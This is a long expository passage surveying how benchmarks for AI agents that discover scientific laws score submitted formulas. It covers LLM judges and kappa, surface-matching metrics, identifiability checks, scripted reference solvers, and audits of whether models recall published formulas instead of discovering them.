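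Comparing the formulas term by term allows partial credit. The scorer splits each formula into its additive terms, then calculates precision, recall and F1, as ActiveSciBench-GRN does for the links in a gene network. Suppose the hidden law is −kA + k′A²/(1 + βA⁴) and an agent submits −kA + cA². Each formula has two terms and they share only −kA, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

The F1 score for term overlap depends on how the formula is written. The NewtonBench law G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 is a single term, so a submission of cm₁m₂/r^1.5 scores 0. If the scorer first expands the square into m₁² + 2m₁m₂ + m₂², the submission matches one of three terms and scores 0.5. Overlap is also a poor measure for laws with only one term. If the law is r^−1.5, submissions of r^−2 and a quadratic both score 0.

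Terms also differ in importance, which a plain count doesn't reflect. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* measures each term's contribution by setting its weight to zero, leaving the other weights unchanged, and recording how much the error on validation data rises. The method uses these values to guide a search, but a scorer could also use them to weight the terms.

However, the values measure how useful a term is for prediction, not whether it is part of the law. If the program removes the squared term from the quadratic, the mean squared error at r = 1, 1.1 and 1.2 rises about nineteenfold, which makes the term look essential even though the hidden law doesn't contain it.

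### How researchers validate LLM judges

Many benchmarks use an LLM judge because it can compare formulas written in different ways. In LLM-SRBench, a program removes comments from the submission and replaces its constants with placeholders. GPT-4o then explains its reasoning and decides whether the submission is equivalent to the hidden law. To test the judge, two of the researchers graded 130 randomly chosen cases, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 123 (94.6%).

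An agreement rate can be misleading when most answers are wrong. If 90% of the submissions are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the humans 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each grader accepts a submission. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

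The 94.6% agreement could mean quite different values of kappa. If the judge and the humans each accepted half of the formulas, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be 0.89. If each accepted about 10%, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.1² + 0.9²), and kappa would be 0.70. Most methods in the LLM-SRBench tests had symbolic accuracy well below 30%, so the true kappa may be closer to 0.70.

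Huang and colleagues report kappa for the five-level score in SciLaws-Parallel, comparing the judge's scores with the majority view of five experts. They sampled 15 submissions from each of nine models, spread across the levels. The experts graded all 135 submissions without knowing which model had written each one or what the judge had decided.

They used a weighted kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one. With scores numbered 1 to 5, it can be written as

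κ = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the experts', and Dₑ is the average expected by chance. A disagreement of one level counts as 1 and a disagreement of four levels counts as 16.

The judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.84, and pairs of experts had kappas between 0.74 and 0.90. But it gave the same score as the experts in only 90 of the 135 cases (66.7%). It was one level off in 43 and further off in two.

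Small disagreements have little effect on an average score if they go in both directions. They matter more for the share of laws that a model recovered completely, because that share depends on distinguishing the top level from the one below it. GPT-6's 42% is therefore less certain than a reader might infer from the kappa of 0.84.

### Judges that are also contestants

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, one of the fourteen models they tested, as the judge. A model may favour its own work even when submissions are anonymous. It might accept an approximation because it would have made the same one, or overlook an error it tends to make. It could also favour other OpenAI models, such as GPT-6, the top model in the test, if they write code in a similar style.

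The results show no sign that GPT-5.4-mini, the judge, strongly favoured its own submissions. It gave them an average of 42.6 out of 100, the second-lowest of the fourteen models. It could also see the hidden law, which leaves less room for subjective judgement than grading an essay. But a low score doesn't rule out favouritism, because an impartial judge might have given an even lower one. The human validation covered only 15 submissions per model, which is too few to detect a modest bias. A better test would be to have a model from another company grade the same submissions and see whether the ranking changes.

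LLM-SRBench has a milder version of the problem. It used GPT-4o to judge formulas from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller related model. It had also used GPT-4o to propose the synthetic terms in LSR-Synth and to check that they were new.

### Surfaces with more than one equation

SurfaceBench has 183 equations, and its designers compare shapes as well as formulas. A sphere of radius R can be written as

- an implicit equation, x² + y² + z² = R²
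- an explicit equation for the height, z = ±√(R² − x² − y²)
- three parametric equations, x = R sin φ cos θ, y = R sin φ sin θ and z = R cos φ.

The law y = r^−1.5 can also be written as y²r³ = 1, which describes the same curve when r and y are positive, but a text comparison would treat the two equations as different answers.

Kabra and colleagues sample many points from the submitted surface and the true one, and align the two sets of points. They then measure how far each point is from the nearest point in the other set. For sets P and Q, the Chamfer distance is

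(1/|P|) Σ min ‖p − q‖² + (1/|Q|) Σ min ‖q − p‖²,

where the first sum runs over the points p in P and the second over the points q in Q. It measures the average mismatch. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point to its nearest neighbour in the other set, so it can reveal a hole or spike that the average hides.

The Hausdorff distance between the quadratic and the curve y = r^−1.5, before any alignment, is 0.014 over the range r = 1 to 1.2 and about 4.9 over r = 1 to 3. A geometric test handles equivalent formulas correctly, but its result, like NMSE, depends on how much of the surface the designers sample.

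Another weakness is that the alignment removes differences in position, rotation and scale, so a sphere of radius 2 matches a sphere of radius 1 exactly. That makes sense if only the shape matters, but in a physical law the radius could be the quantity the agent was supposed to find.

The table shows results for four methods on explicit and implicit surfaces. The first three use GPT-4o-mini. OpenEvolve is an open-source program in which a language model repeatedly revises code.

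| Method | Explicit: symbolic accuracy | Explicit: Chamfer distance | Implicit: symbolic accuracy | Implicit: Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 50% | 2.69 | 12% | 1.85 |
| LaSR | 35% | 4.30 | 6% | 5.04 |
| LLM-SR | 30% | 7.08 | 10% | 2.20 |
| PySR | 25% | 0.13 | 5% | 1.64 |

On explicit surfaces, OpenEvolve found the right form twice as often as PySR, but its average distance from the true surface was about twenty times as large. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the language models often find the right kind of formula but fit its constants badly, like the agent that submits 1.2r^−1.5. On implicit surfaces, they find that the shapes are fairly close but the formulas are wrong.

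The averages alone don't prove this, because half of OpenEvolve's explicit formulas had the wrong form, and a few of those with very large errors could account for the whole gap. Kabra and colleagues also examined ten equations individually. They saw both failures to find the right family of functions and failures to combine or fit the functions properly. They consider poor fitting the main problem, but ten equations are a small sample.

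The scoring rule greatly affected the results. When Kabra and colleagues required an exact match apart from trivial simplifications, the language-model methods recovered 4% of the equations. The LLM judge, which accepted any values for the constants, counted them as recovering 10% to 50% of the explicit surfaces and 2% to 13% of the implicit ones.

### When good predictions go with the right form

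On LLM-SRBench, which method ranks higher can depend on the measure. With GPT-4o-mini on LSR-Transform, LaSR's formulas predicted within 10% on more tasks than LLM-SR's (50.5% against 39.6%), but LLM-SR's had the right form more often (31.5% against 6.3%).

Shojaee and colleagues averaged results over LSR-Synth for each combination of method and language model. They found a strong correlation between symbolic accuracy, which measures how often a combination found the right form, and fit on out-of-distribution tests. They take this as support for both the out-of-distribution test and the LLM judge.

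Huang and colleagues report what looks like the opposite. Across tasks, the correlation between GPT-6's fit score and its structure score was only 0.06, so GPT-6 was hardly more likely to recover the hidden law on tasks where its formulas fitted well.

The two findings don't directly conflict. Shojaee and colleagues compared whole methods, and a strong method tends to do better at both fitting data and recovering laws. Huang and colleagues also found a high correlation between the two, 0.83, when they compared the averages of their fourteen models. A model can be good at both overall without succeeding at both on the same tasks.

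The two scores for GPT-6 are also for different formulas. The fit score comes from the real data in SciLaws-Real, and the structure score from the simulator in SciLaws-Parallel. Each task poses the same scientific problem in both parts, but with a different target, so success in one part doesn't show whether the formula submitted in the other was right. In the carbon dioxide task, GPT-5.5 fitted the real record with a cubic trend and three seasonal waves, and beat the best published formula. In the simulator, it submitted a quadratic instead of the hidden exponential.

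The way Huang and colleagues score fit may weaken the correlation further. For most measures the score is

1 − m/(2m_ref),

where m is the submission's error and m_ref is the error of the best published formula. A tie scores 0.5. An error twice as large as the published one scores 0, and so does anything worse. On the proton task, eight of the fourteen models scored 0, which hides any differences between them.

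In one comparison, Huang and colleagues did use the same formulas on the same data. Each real-data task had a checklist of scientific requirements, such as that a quantity must never be negative. They compared pairs of submissions and counted how often the one with the better fit also satisfied more of the checklist, with ties counting as half. The rate was 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 66.4% when the difference in fit was large.

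In a task about how gold nuclei absorb neutrons, for example, Qwen3.7-Max's formula had the best fit of any model's, but it included a second absorption peak that wasn't in the data. A checklist is not the same as a hidden law, but the result shows the risk of choosing between formulas by fit alone.

### Diagnosing a formula that fails

A single error score shows that a formula is wrong but not how to fix it. *From Score to Diagnosis* presents PostDiag, a tool that works with any search program because it needs only the formula and the data. PostDiag divides the data into one set for fitting the constants and another for checking the result, then groups nearby points in the second set into overlapping patches.

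In each patch, PostDiag compares the formula's average value (the level), slope (the trend), and departure from a straight line (the roughness) with those of the data. It weights the differences and averages them over all the patches to measure how well the formula can follow the data. It also refits the constants to random resamples of the data and measures how much the predictions change.

| | Predictions stable | Predictions unstable |
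|---|---|---|
| Formula follows the data | Preserve | Simplify |
| Formula doesn't follow the data | Repair | Rewrite |

Suppose PostDiag receives a quadratic and data from r = 1 to 3. If it fits the quadratic to the law's values at r = 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the curve falls only from 0.215 to 0.213 between the last two points, while the law falls from 0.253 to 0.192. Their averages over that interval are close, but the law falls much more steeply. If the fit is stable, the verdict is to repair the formula, and a language model uses the evidence to revise it.

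With data only from r = 1 to 1.2, the quadratic would follow the law closely and probably stay stable, so PostDiag would keep it. PostDiag can show where a formula disagrees with the data, but it can't detect an error that appears only outside the range of the data. The researchers report that adding PostDiag to seven search programs improved accuracy and sped up progress in tests on LSR-Synth.

PostDiag examines the formula, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in the agent's behaviour. They sorted the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite into four types. On NewtonBench, the most common was a claim that the agent's data didn't support. On ActiveSciBench-Chem, it was a search that covered too few kinds of formula. In about a quarter of the failures on both benchmarks, the agent noticed conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. A score for the equation alone can't distinguish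 these types of failure, because two agents could submit the same wrong equation for different reasons.

### What a defensible scoring rule would combine

A good rule would score the form of the law and its constants separately. Because the designers have the hidden law, they can generate exact data over a wide range and refit the constants in the submitted formula while keeping its exponents fixed. The formula 1.2r^−1.5 would then match the law exactly, while r^−2 and a quadratic would not match for any choice of constants. If refitting reduces a term to zero, the scorer can mark that term as unnecessary, which closes the loophole in the SurfaceBench rule.

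Computer algebra could confirm the clear cases, and an LLM could judge the formulas that the algebra program can't handle. The judge should not be one of the models being tested. The benchmark's designers should report kappa as well as agreement, and check how reliably the judge distinguishes a nearly complete law from a complete one.

The scorer would then test the formula, with the agent's own constants, on inputs outside the range the agent used in its experiments. Logarithmic error suits quantities that are always positive and cover a wide range, while NMSE is safer for quantities that pass through zero. The scores for form and prediction should appear side by side, because an average would give similar marks to an agent that found the right law but poor constants and one that found a wrong law that happens to fit. DiscoverPhysics already requires a run to pass on both prediction and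 explanation.

Even this rule would be unfair to an agent that could measure only between r = 1 and 1.2 with errors of 2%, because the agent would have had little chance of telling the quadratic from the hidden law.

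## Checking that the hidden law can be found

When an agent submits the wrong law, the benchmark may be at fault. The allowed experiments may give the same results under the hidden law and a rival law. The budget may be too small for the experiments that would distinguish them, or noise may hide the difference.

An agent that can measure only between r = 1 and 1.2, with errors of 2%, would struggle to distinguish the hidden law r^−1.5 from a quadratic. A quadratic with well-chosen coefficients stays within 0.05% of the law over this range. To reduce the random error to that size, the agent would have to average (2/0.05)² = 1,600 measurements at a single distance. But one measurement at r = 3 would be enough to tell the two apart, because the quadratic's prediction there is about 18 times the law's value.

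### What identifiability means

A hidden law is identifiable if the permitted experiments can distinguish it from rival laws. It is structurally identifiable if perfect data would be enough, and practically identifiable if realistic data would be. In the example above, the agent could distinguish the law from the quadratic with perfect data, but not with 200 noisy measurements.

Sometimes even perfect data aren't enough to identify the hidden law. If y = abx and the agent can only choose x and measure y, it can find the product ab but not a or b separately. For example, a = 2 and b = 3 give the same y as a = 1 and b = 6 for every x.

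*LLM-IDEA*, published in October 2026, describes an agent with a program that detects this problem. The program calculates how each prediction changes when each constant changes slightly. At a = 2 and b = 3, a small increase ε in a raises y by 3εx, and the same increase in b raises y by 2εx, so raising a by 2ε while lowering b by 3ε leaves every prediction almost unchanged. The matrix of these effects has rank 1, although there are two constants to find.

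The same thing happens in medicine. After a patient swallows a drug, its concentration in the blood depends on the fraction absorbed, F, and the volume it spreads through, V, only through the ratio F/V. In the program's test of this model, sampling more often or for longer did not separate F from V. An intravenous dose did, because all of the drug enters the blood, so F is 1.

When an agent stops making progress, the program returns one of three verdicts. The first is that the data are already sufficient, so the agent should keep searching for the law. The second is that another experiment of the same kind may help. The third is that no experiment of that kind can help, as with swallowed doses, so the agent should change its method or report only the combination it can measure.

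A test based on small changes can be misleading. If y = b³x² and b is 0, a tiny change in b has almost no effect, but a larger one is easy to measure. The program therefore repeats the calculation at nearby values before it rules out a class of experiments.

### A hidden charge in the Alien Universe

*LLM-IDEA* also introduces the Alien Universe, a simulated world in which the researchers can make part of a law identifiable or not. Two bodies move under an attraction and a repulsion:

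attraction = Gm₁m₂(1/r² + α/r^3.5)

repulsion = βs₁s₂(1 − cos γr)/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, s₁ and s₂ are hidden charges, and the Greek letters and G are constants. The product s₁s₂ also affects how the bodies respond to sideways motion. The agent receives times, positions, velocities and masses, but not the charges.

If the agent sees only one pair of charges, it can't discover how the force depends on them. With β = 0.02 and two charges of 1, the strength of the repulsion, βs₁s₂, is 0.02. Charges of 2 and 0.5 produce the same paths, and so does a law with no charges and a fixed strength of 0.02. The agent can detect the extra force but has no evidence that it comes from a property of the bodies.

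A family of systems can supply that evidence. Suppose the agent observes three pairs of bodies with equal masses, and the product of their hidden charges, s₁s₂, is 1, 2 and 4. The repulsion strengths are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, so no single constant fits all three, and the bodies must differ in some way the agent can't see. The agent still can't determine the individual charges, because doubling every charge and dividing the constants that multiply s₁s₂ by four would leave every path unchanged.

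The scorer is a program and uses no LLM judge. It checks for four findings in order and stops giving credit at the first one the agent missed: the inverse-square attraction, the r^−3.5 correction, the existence of a hidden property, and the force law for that property. For the third finding, the scorer tests the submitted law on systems with charge products the agent hasn't seen, and gives credit only if scaling the force with the charge product reduces the error by more than a single fixed strength could.

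Agents made at least the first three findings in all eight runs with a family of systems, but in only one of eight runs with a single configuration. This mostly confirms that the switch works. The instructions for the family told the agents that the bodies differed in an unobserved property, which is most of the third finding. These agents also had extra fitting tools. Without these tools, agents still passed the check for the hidden property in all eight runs, but made all of the first three findings in only two.

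The scorer also had an identifiability problem. It accepted only correction exponents within 0.3 of the true value, 3.5. But over the distances the orbits covered, the best-fitting exponent was about 2.95, probably because the hidden charge also affected the motion. A submission with r^−3 failed, although it fitted slightly better than one with r^−3.4, which passed.

### Two unfair questions in DiscoverPhysics

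The researchers also used their program to check the 11 public worlds of DiscoverPhysics. In two of them, an explanation earns top marks only if it attributes the force to a fractional Laplacian rather than an ordinary power law. But the fractional operator produces exactly a power law, so no experiment can distinguish the two descriptions.

One of these is the world where Qwen3.5-397B got 5 out of 10 for describing an inverse-square force, which is the force the simulator uses. The rubric also describes the force as fading more slowly than ordinary two-dimensional gravity, but it fades faster.

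In these two worlds, models predicted the motion accurately in 15 cases, and their explanations failed in all 15. In the worlds the program judged identifiable, explanations failed in 5 of 9 such cases. The difference fits the researchers' argument, but all 15 cases come from two worlds, which may be hard to explain for other reasons too.

Other worlds are fair but require well-chosen experiments. In the extra-dimensions world, the agent has to find the distance at which the force changes form, to within 0.30. Repeating the default experiment would leave an uncertainty of 1.19, while a better experiment reduces it to 0.026. Only 5 of the 65 experiments the researchers considered could determine the distance precisely enough. In the dark-matter world, the default experiment is sufficient, so the poor results there are due to the models themselves.

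### Scripted solvers in Openhagen Worlds

Openhagen Worlds, released in November 2026, checks each task before an agent sees it and rejects any whose allowed experiments can't make the necessary distinctions. Lorup wrote generators for 27 families of tasks, including circuit faults, reaction kinetics and causal inference. A deterministic verifier, a program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, marks the agent's submission right or wrong. For example, if the answer is a rule about triples of numbers, the verifier compares it with the hidden rule on all 1,000 possible triples.

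Each family also has a reference solver, a script that receives only the information available to the agent. It tracks the hypotheses that fit the evidence, runs the experiment that divides them best, and answers when one remains. In the easiest group-testing task, one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the agent may test five pools of samples. Each test can halve the number of candidates, so five tests are just enough. With four, two candidates would remain, and even a perfect agent would have to guess.

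A published example shows how the task description can make a law identifiable. The agent has to find the direct causes of a variable called "growth" by setting other variables to chosen values. The reference solver raised humidity by about 4.9 units, and both growth and pressure increased. It then raised pressure alone, and growth increased by about 1.3 for each unit of pressure. At that rate, the pressure increase in the first experiment accounts for the growth increase to within about 0.5.

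Under the rules, a direct cause changes growth by at least 0.6 per unit, so a direct effect of humidity would have raised or lowered growth by about 3. The solver correctly named pressure as the only direct cause. Without that minimum, noise could have hidden a weak direct effect of humidity.

An agent that only analysed the original observations would have blamed humidity too, because an unseen factor affects both humidity and growth. Lorup tests shortcuts like this on 64 trial tasks at each difficulty level. The two main scripted players have their own limits, and no other shortcut may succeed more than 35% of the time. One shortcut takes measurements only at the two safety limits. Another submits the correct answer to a different task, and on the harder levels a third uses the strategy that solves the level below. A shortcut that nobody has scripted could still go undetected.

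Another script runs every allowed experiment in a fixed order and then analyses the results as the reference solver would. It solves 98% to 100% of the tasks on distinguishing reaction mechanisms, so the hard part of those tasks is the analysis. It solves only 2% to 28% of the tasks with hidden rules about numbers, so for those the agent has to choose its experiments well.

The table shows how many of 84 withheld tasks each system solved. The tasks come from the harder levels, and half of them are campaigns about a single hidden system.

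| System | Single questions (42) | Campaigns of 3 or 5 stages (28) | Campaigns of 8 or more stages (14) | All (84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solver | 38 | 28 | 13 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 | 8 | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort | 29 | 21 | 7 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, default effort | 19 | 11 | 2 | 32 |

The reference solver's 79 successes are good evidence that the experiments and budget were adequate on those tasks, but its five failures don't prove that the other tasks were impossible. The solver had an advantage because its programmer had already worked out how to represent the possible answers. Human solvers can also be used to check that tasks are solvable, as the scientists were in DiscoveryWorld, but a person's failure is even weaker evidence that a task is impossible.

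Much of Flash's difficulty at default effort came from its token limit. On the harder levels, 27% of its decisions reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. At maximum effort the limit was 393,216, and Flash never reached it. Lorup also designed these levels to be hard for Flash at default effort, so Flash's score of 32 is a poor basis for comparing it with other models.

Memory was the main obstacle in the longest campaigns, where old results disappear from view and the agent has to keep notes. On a larger set of group-testing campaigns, Flash at default effort solved 96% of five-stage campaigns and 6% of eight-stage ones.

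### How few measurements NewtonBench tasks need

NewtonBench allows 200 experiments per task, but many of its laws need far fewer. If a force has the form G′m₁ᵃm₂ᵇrᶜ, taking logarithms gives

log F = log G′ + a log m₁ + b log m₂ + c log r.

The law has four unknowns, so an agent that already knows its form can determine them with four well-chosen exact measurements. An agent needs more measurements to discover the form or check it.

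*Explore, Then Commit* (October 2026) tested a method that splits the work between a language model and a program. The program first varies one input at a time and estimates an exponent for each. The model then proposes up to five laws, and the program takes up to four measurements at a time where the laws' predictions differ most. Finally, the model writes its answer from a fresh prompt containing the data and any draft law. The prompt omits the earlier discussion, which might tie the model to its first idea.

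The table compares this method with an ordinary agent on medium-difficulty laws. All the agents could use Python.

| Model | Method | Measurements per task | Correct laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Ordinary agent | 22.5 | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Explore, then commit | 8.6 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary agent | 43.0 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Explore, then commit | 8.9 | 43.1% |

The choice of measurements probably didn't make the difference. When the program chose them at random after the first few, GPT-4.1 found 11 of 24 laws, compared with 10 under each of two rules that selected for disagreement. GPT-4.1-mini found 9 with random choices and 10 with either rule. The ordinary agents could take more than four measurements at a time and didn't receive the estimated exponents, so either difference could explain much of the saving.

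More data might not have helped the ordinary agents. Without Python, GPT-4.1 took an average of 95 measurements and found 16.7% of the laws. In three areas of physics, including simple harmonic motion, neither model found the law with any method.

These figures apply only to the simplest setting, in which the agent measures the target quantity directly and without error. Even tiny measurement errors lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on NewtonBench, so about nine measurements may be too few when there is noise. Both models are also old, and a stronger one might need fewer measurements.

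### Questions without an answer

*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) tests whether language models say so when the evidence can't settle a question, as a good scientist would. A program generates the data files of a fictional research project from a seed, then writes questions about them, some of which can't be answered from the data.

One question is about the median amount of glucose left after fermentation at a certain temperature, acidity and quantity of biomass. It can't be answered if no row of data meets all the conditions. Because the program generated the data, it can identify such questions without human judgement.

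GPT-5.4 answered 49.2% of all the questions correctly, the best result of five models, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 43.7%. Both were better at recognising unanswerable questions, with precision and recall between 80% and 83%. At 80% recall, a model still answers one in five of the unanswerable questions.

The three open models had high precision but low recall in declining to answer, so they were usually right when they declined but often answered when they should have declined. Bentham and Srikumar caution that these models often made an earlier mistake, such as selecting the wrong files, and never got far enough to notice that the data were missing.

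They also acknowledge that their questions cover only a narrow kind of uncertainty. Finding that no rows match is easier than realising that two laws fit every possible measurement equally well. A closer test for law discovery would be to ask an agent for the two separate charges in the Alien Universe and give credit only if it says that the observations can't determine them.

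## Checking that success does not come from known science

An agent can succeed on an invented law without discovering much if the task is too close to known science. The variable names may reveal the law, or the change to a known law may be easy to guess. The new terms may come from a set so small that a program can try them all. The benchmark may also end up in the training data of later models.

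### Removing names and context

To stop a model from recognising a law by its column headings, a designer can rename the columns x₁, x₂ and x₃ and remove the problem description. But the model may still recognise the law from the data. If the output falls to a quarter whenever x₃ doubles, for example, a model trained on physics will recognise an inverse-square law.

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a set of interactive physics simulations in which researchers control how much prior knowledge the agent receives. The agent has to probe each system, collect data under constraints and propose the underlying law. Researchers can measure how much a model relies on prior knowledge by running the same problem with more and less background information. Chen and colleagues report that tests of baseline models revealed differences linked to both prior knowledge and problem complexity.

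In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of names on LSR-Synth, the part of LLM-SRBench that adds invented terms to familiar laws. They asked a language model to propose terms that might appear in each equation, and a program then searched for the best combination. The model was given the real variable names and a description of the scientific field in one condition, and anonymous symbols with no description in the other. In both conditions, it was also given the ranges of the data and some of their features, such as whether they were periodic.

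The search found formulas accurate to within 1% on 49.8% of tasks when it had the names and 41.1% when it didn't, so most of these successes didn't depend on the names. The names mattered more for finding the right form, which the search did on 8.1% of tasks with them and 2.7% without.

A lower score without names doesn't prove that the names gave away the answer. A chemist told that a variable is a concentration knows that it can't be negative and that reactions often level off, which helps even with a law that nobody has seen before. Replacing names with anonymous symbols removes this legitimate help along with any leaked answer. Names matter only if they carry information about the hidden law, and the gene names in LUCA didn't.

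### Guessing the law without data

Removing the laws that one model can guess doesn't stop a stronger model from guessing others. LLM-SRBench filtered its rearranged equations this way. In the original tests, the best score without seeing the data was 7.2%, but GPT-4.1 later reached 35.1%.

A baseline that allows one guess also underestimates how much recall can help. Suppose a model writes the right formula in 5% of its attempts. A data-blind test with one guess gives it a 5% chance of success. If a search program asks the same model for 100 formulas, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

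1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

The program then uses the data to pick out the right formula, so the result looks like discovery even though the formula came from memory. The methods in the original LLM-SRBench tests could call the model 1,000 times per task, so the gap between 7.2% and their best score of 31.5% should not all be credited to inference. A fairer baseline would let the model make as many guesses without data as it can with data, and check whether any of them has the right form.

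Designers can make an altered law harder to guess by changing several parts of it or choosing unusual values. If a law's exponent could only be 1, 1.5, 2.5 or 3, an agent could choose between them with two measurements. An exponent of 2.6 is harder to anticipate. The models that tried to guess NewtonBench's laws without data never succeeded. But each further change risks making the law less plausible.

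### An audit of 118 published formulas

Huang and colleagues tested whether their fourteen models could recall the published formulas behind SciLaws-Parallel. They gave each model the quantity to predict and the names, units and typical ranges of the inputs, but no data and no reference to the source paper. Each model tried five times to write the standard formula, and the researchers counted it as recalled if at least three attempts had the published form. GPT-4.1 judged the matches and agreed with the majority of five experts in 89% of the cases the experts checked.

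| Formulas | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled by all fourteen models | 11 | 9.3% |
| Recalled by some models | 61 | 51.7% |
| Recalled by no model | 46 | 39.0% |

The 11 formulas that every model recalled include the Beer–Lambert law of absorption and the Gutenberg–Richter law, which relates the number of earthquakes to their size. Recall ranged from 15.3% of the formulas for GPT-4o-mini to 44.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 recalled 33.9%, less than half its score on textbook physics formulas. Choosing formulas from current research therefore reduces recall considerably but does not eliminate it.

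The three-out-of-five rule may make some formulas look less familiar than they are. A model that writes the right formula 40% of the time would pass only about 32% of the time. Models may therefore occasionally produce some of the 46 formulas that none of them recalled under this rule, which would be enough for a search with many attempts.

On real data, the models beat the best published formula in 36% of cases when none of them could recall it, and in 12% when all of them could. Recalling a formula may have made the models less likely to search for a better one. On a task about how gravity varies over the Earth's surface, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted the formula it remembered and tied with the published result. Another possible explanation is that some formulas are well known because they are hard to improve.

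Knowing the published form of a law doesn't reveal the terms added to it, as the failures on the altered Beer–Lambert law showed. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law almost as often for the 46 formulas that no model recalled (39%) as for all the tasks (42%).

The audit covers the published formulas but not the terms the designers added, so it can't show how often a model could have guessed a plausible addition without data. Running the same test on the altered laws would measure this.

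### Familiar laws and their altered twins

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models abandon a familiar law when the evidence contradicts it. It pairs each real relation with an altered one that has the same inputs, ranges and experimental rules, so a difference in scores comes from the relation itself.

The period of a real pendulum is proportional to the square root of its length and doesn't depend on the mass of the bob. One change listed for the altered version makes the period grow with the mass to the power 0.25. With this change alone, a bob of 0.8 kg would take twice as long to swing as one of 0.05 kg. Zhao and colleagues also checked that the equation for each version fails the accuracy test on the other, so an agent can't pass both with one formula.

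The benchmark has 20 classic relations, such as Ohm's law and Coulomb's law, and 24 relations from recent papers. In discovery tasks, the agent has to propose the formula itself. In identification tasks, it gets a formula that combines the two versions,

G = (1 − s)g + sg′,

where g is the real relation, g′ is the altered one and s is either 0 or 1. The agent has to work out which version generates the data.

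Agents attempt each task under three protocols. Under the prior-only protocol, they get no data. Under the fixed protocol, they get observations that the researchers chose in advance (four in the main tests). Under the adaptive protocol, they choose their own experiments. Before each experiment, they must state at least two hypotheses and predict the result under each one.

An attempt meets the weaker standard if every prediction on hidden inputs is within a fixed tolerance. The strict standard also requires the exact formula. The table covers six of the nine models and shows their success by the weaker standard on discovery tasks with the classic relations.

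| Model | Familiar law: no data | Familiar law: four observations | Familiar law: own experiments | Altered law: no data | Altered law: four observations | Altered law: own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 100% | 98.3% | 0% | 18.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 18.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 0% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
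| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 51.7% | 86.7% | 48.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 51.7% | 78.3% | 36.7% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Without data, these models predicted the familiar laws correctly in at least half of their attempts, but none of the nine models ever predicted an altered law correctly. The alterations therefore prevented the models from succeeding through known science alone, as the designers intended.

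With four observations, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded when the law was familiar but only a fifth of the time when it was altered. Four measurements can be enough to check a remembered formula and set its constants, but they are often too few to find a new formula with several inputs.

When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments, its success rate on altered laws rose to 95.0%. Much of this gain probably came from more data, since the adaptive protocol does not limit the number of experiments. On the altered versions of the recent relations, it succeeded in 65.3% of attempts when researchers chose eight observations for it, but in only 30.6% within its first eight steps when it chose its own.

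The weaker models did worse on altered laws when they ran their own experiments, but they did worse on familiar laws too, so poor experiments probably explain some of their failures. The identification tasks give clearer evidence of a bias towards familiar laws because the agent is given both formulas. With four observations, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 95.0% of the time when the familiar law was right and 45.0% when the altered one was. For Qwen3.7 Plus, the figures were 86.7% and 40.0%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in both cases. The altered formulas may also be harder to calculate with, so bias might not explain the whole difference.

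The prior-only results show why identification tasks need both familiar and altered versions. Without data, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 73.3% of attempts when the familiar law was right and in 31.7% when the altered one was. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the model were guessing between two formulas. On a benchmark with only altered versions, it would have succeeded nearly a third of the time without seeing any data.

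GPT-6 Astra's score on the altered classic laws falls from 95.0% to 1.7% under the strict standard, and no other model found a single exact formula. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar priors may keep models from accepting altered relations, but this doesn't fit GPT-6 Astra's results very well. The familiar equation fails the accuracy test on the altered version, so an attempt that passes must have used a different equation. Zhao and colleagues also observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can predict well without having the right form.

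They also warned every agent that the world might not follow familiar laws, so the results may underestimate how strongly a model would hold on to a familiar law without that warning.

### Invented laws made of ordinary terms

An invented law can be new as a whole even if all its parts are ordinary. Yao and colleagues studied this problem in LSR-Synth. They call a law library-reachable if a program can recover it from a fixed list of terms, within a set budget, without knowing what the variables mean. An agent that finds such a law may never have seen it in training, but its success doesn't show that it needed scientific knowledge.

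The researchers built a fixed bank of terms from the operators used in LaSR, an earlier search method. For a task with one variable v, the bank contains ten terms:

v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), e^(av), e^(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|^a

Here a is a constant that the program adjusts to fit the data. Tasks with two variables have 30 candidate terms and tasks with three have 60, including some products.

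They compared this bank with terms from a language model, which proposed 14 for each task. A program added up to 20 products of these terms. The third option was to combine the model's terms with the bank. The same search program then worked through each list:

1. It starts with a formula that contains each variable on its own.
2. It tries adding each candidate term, refitting all the constants each time.
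3. It keeps the term that reduces the error most.
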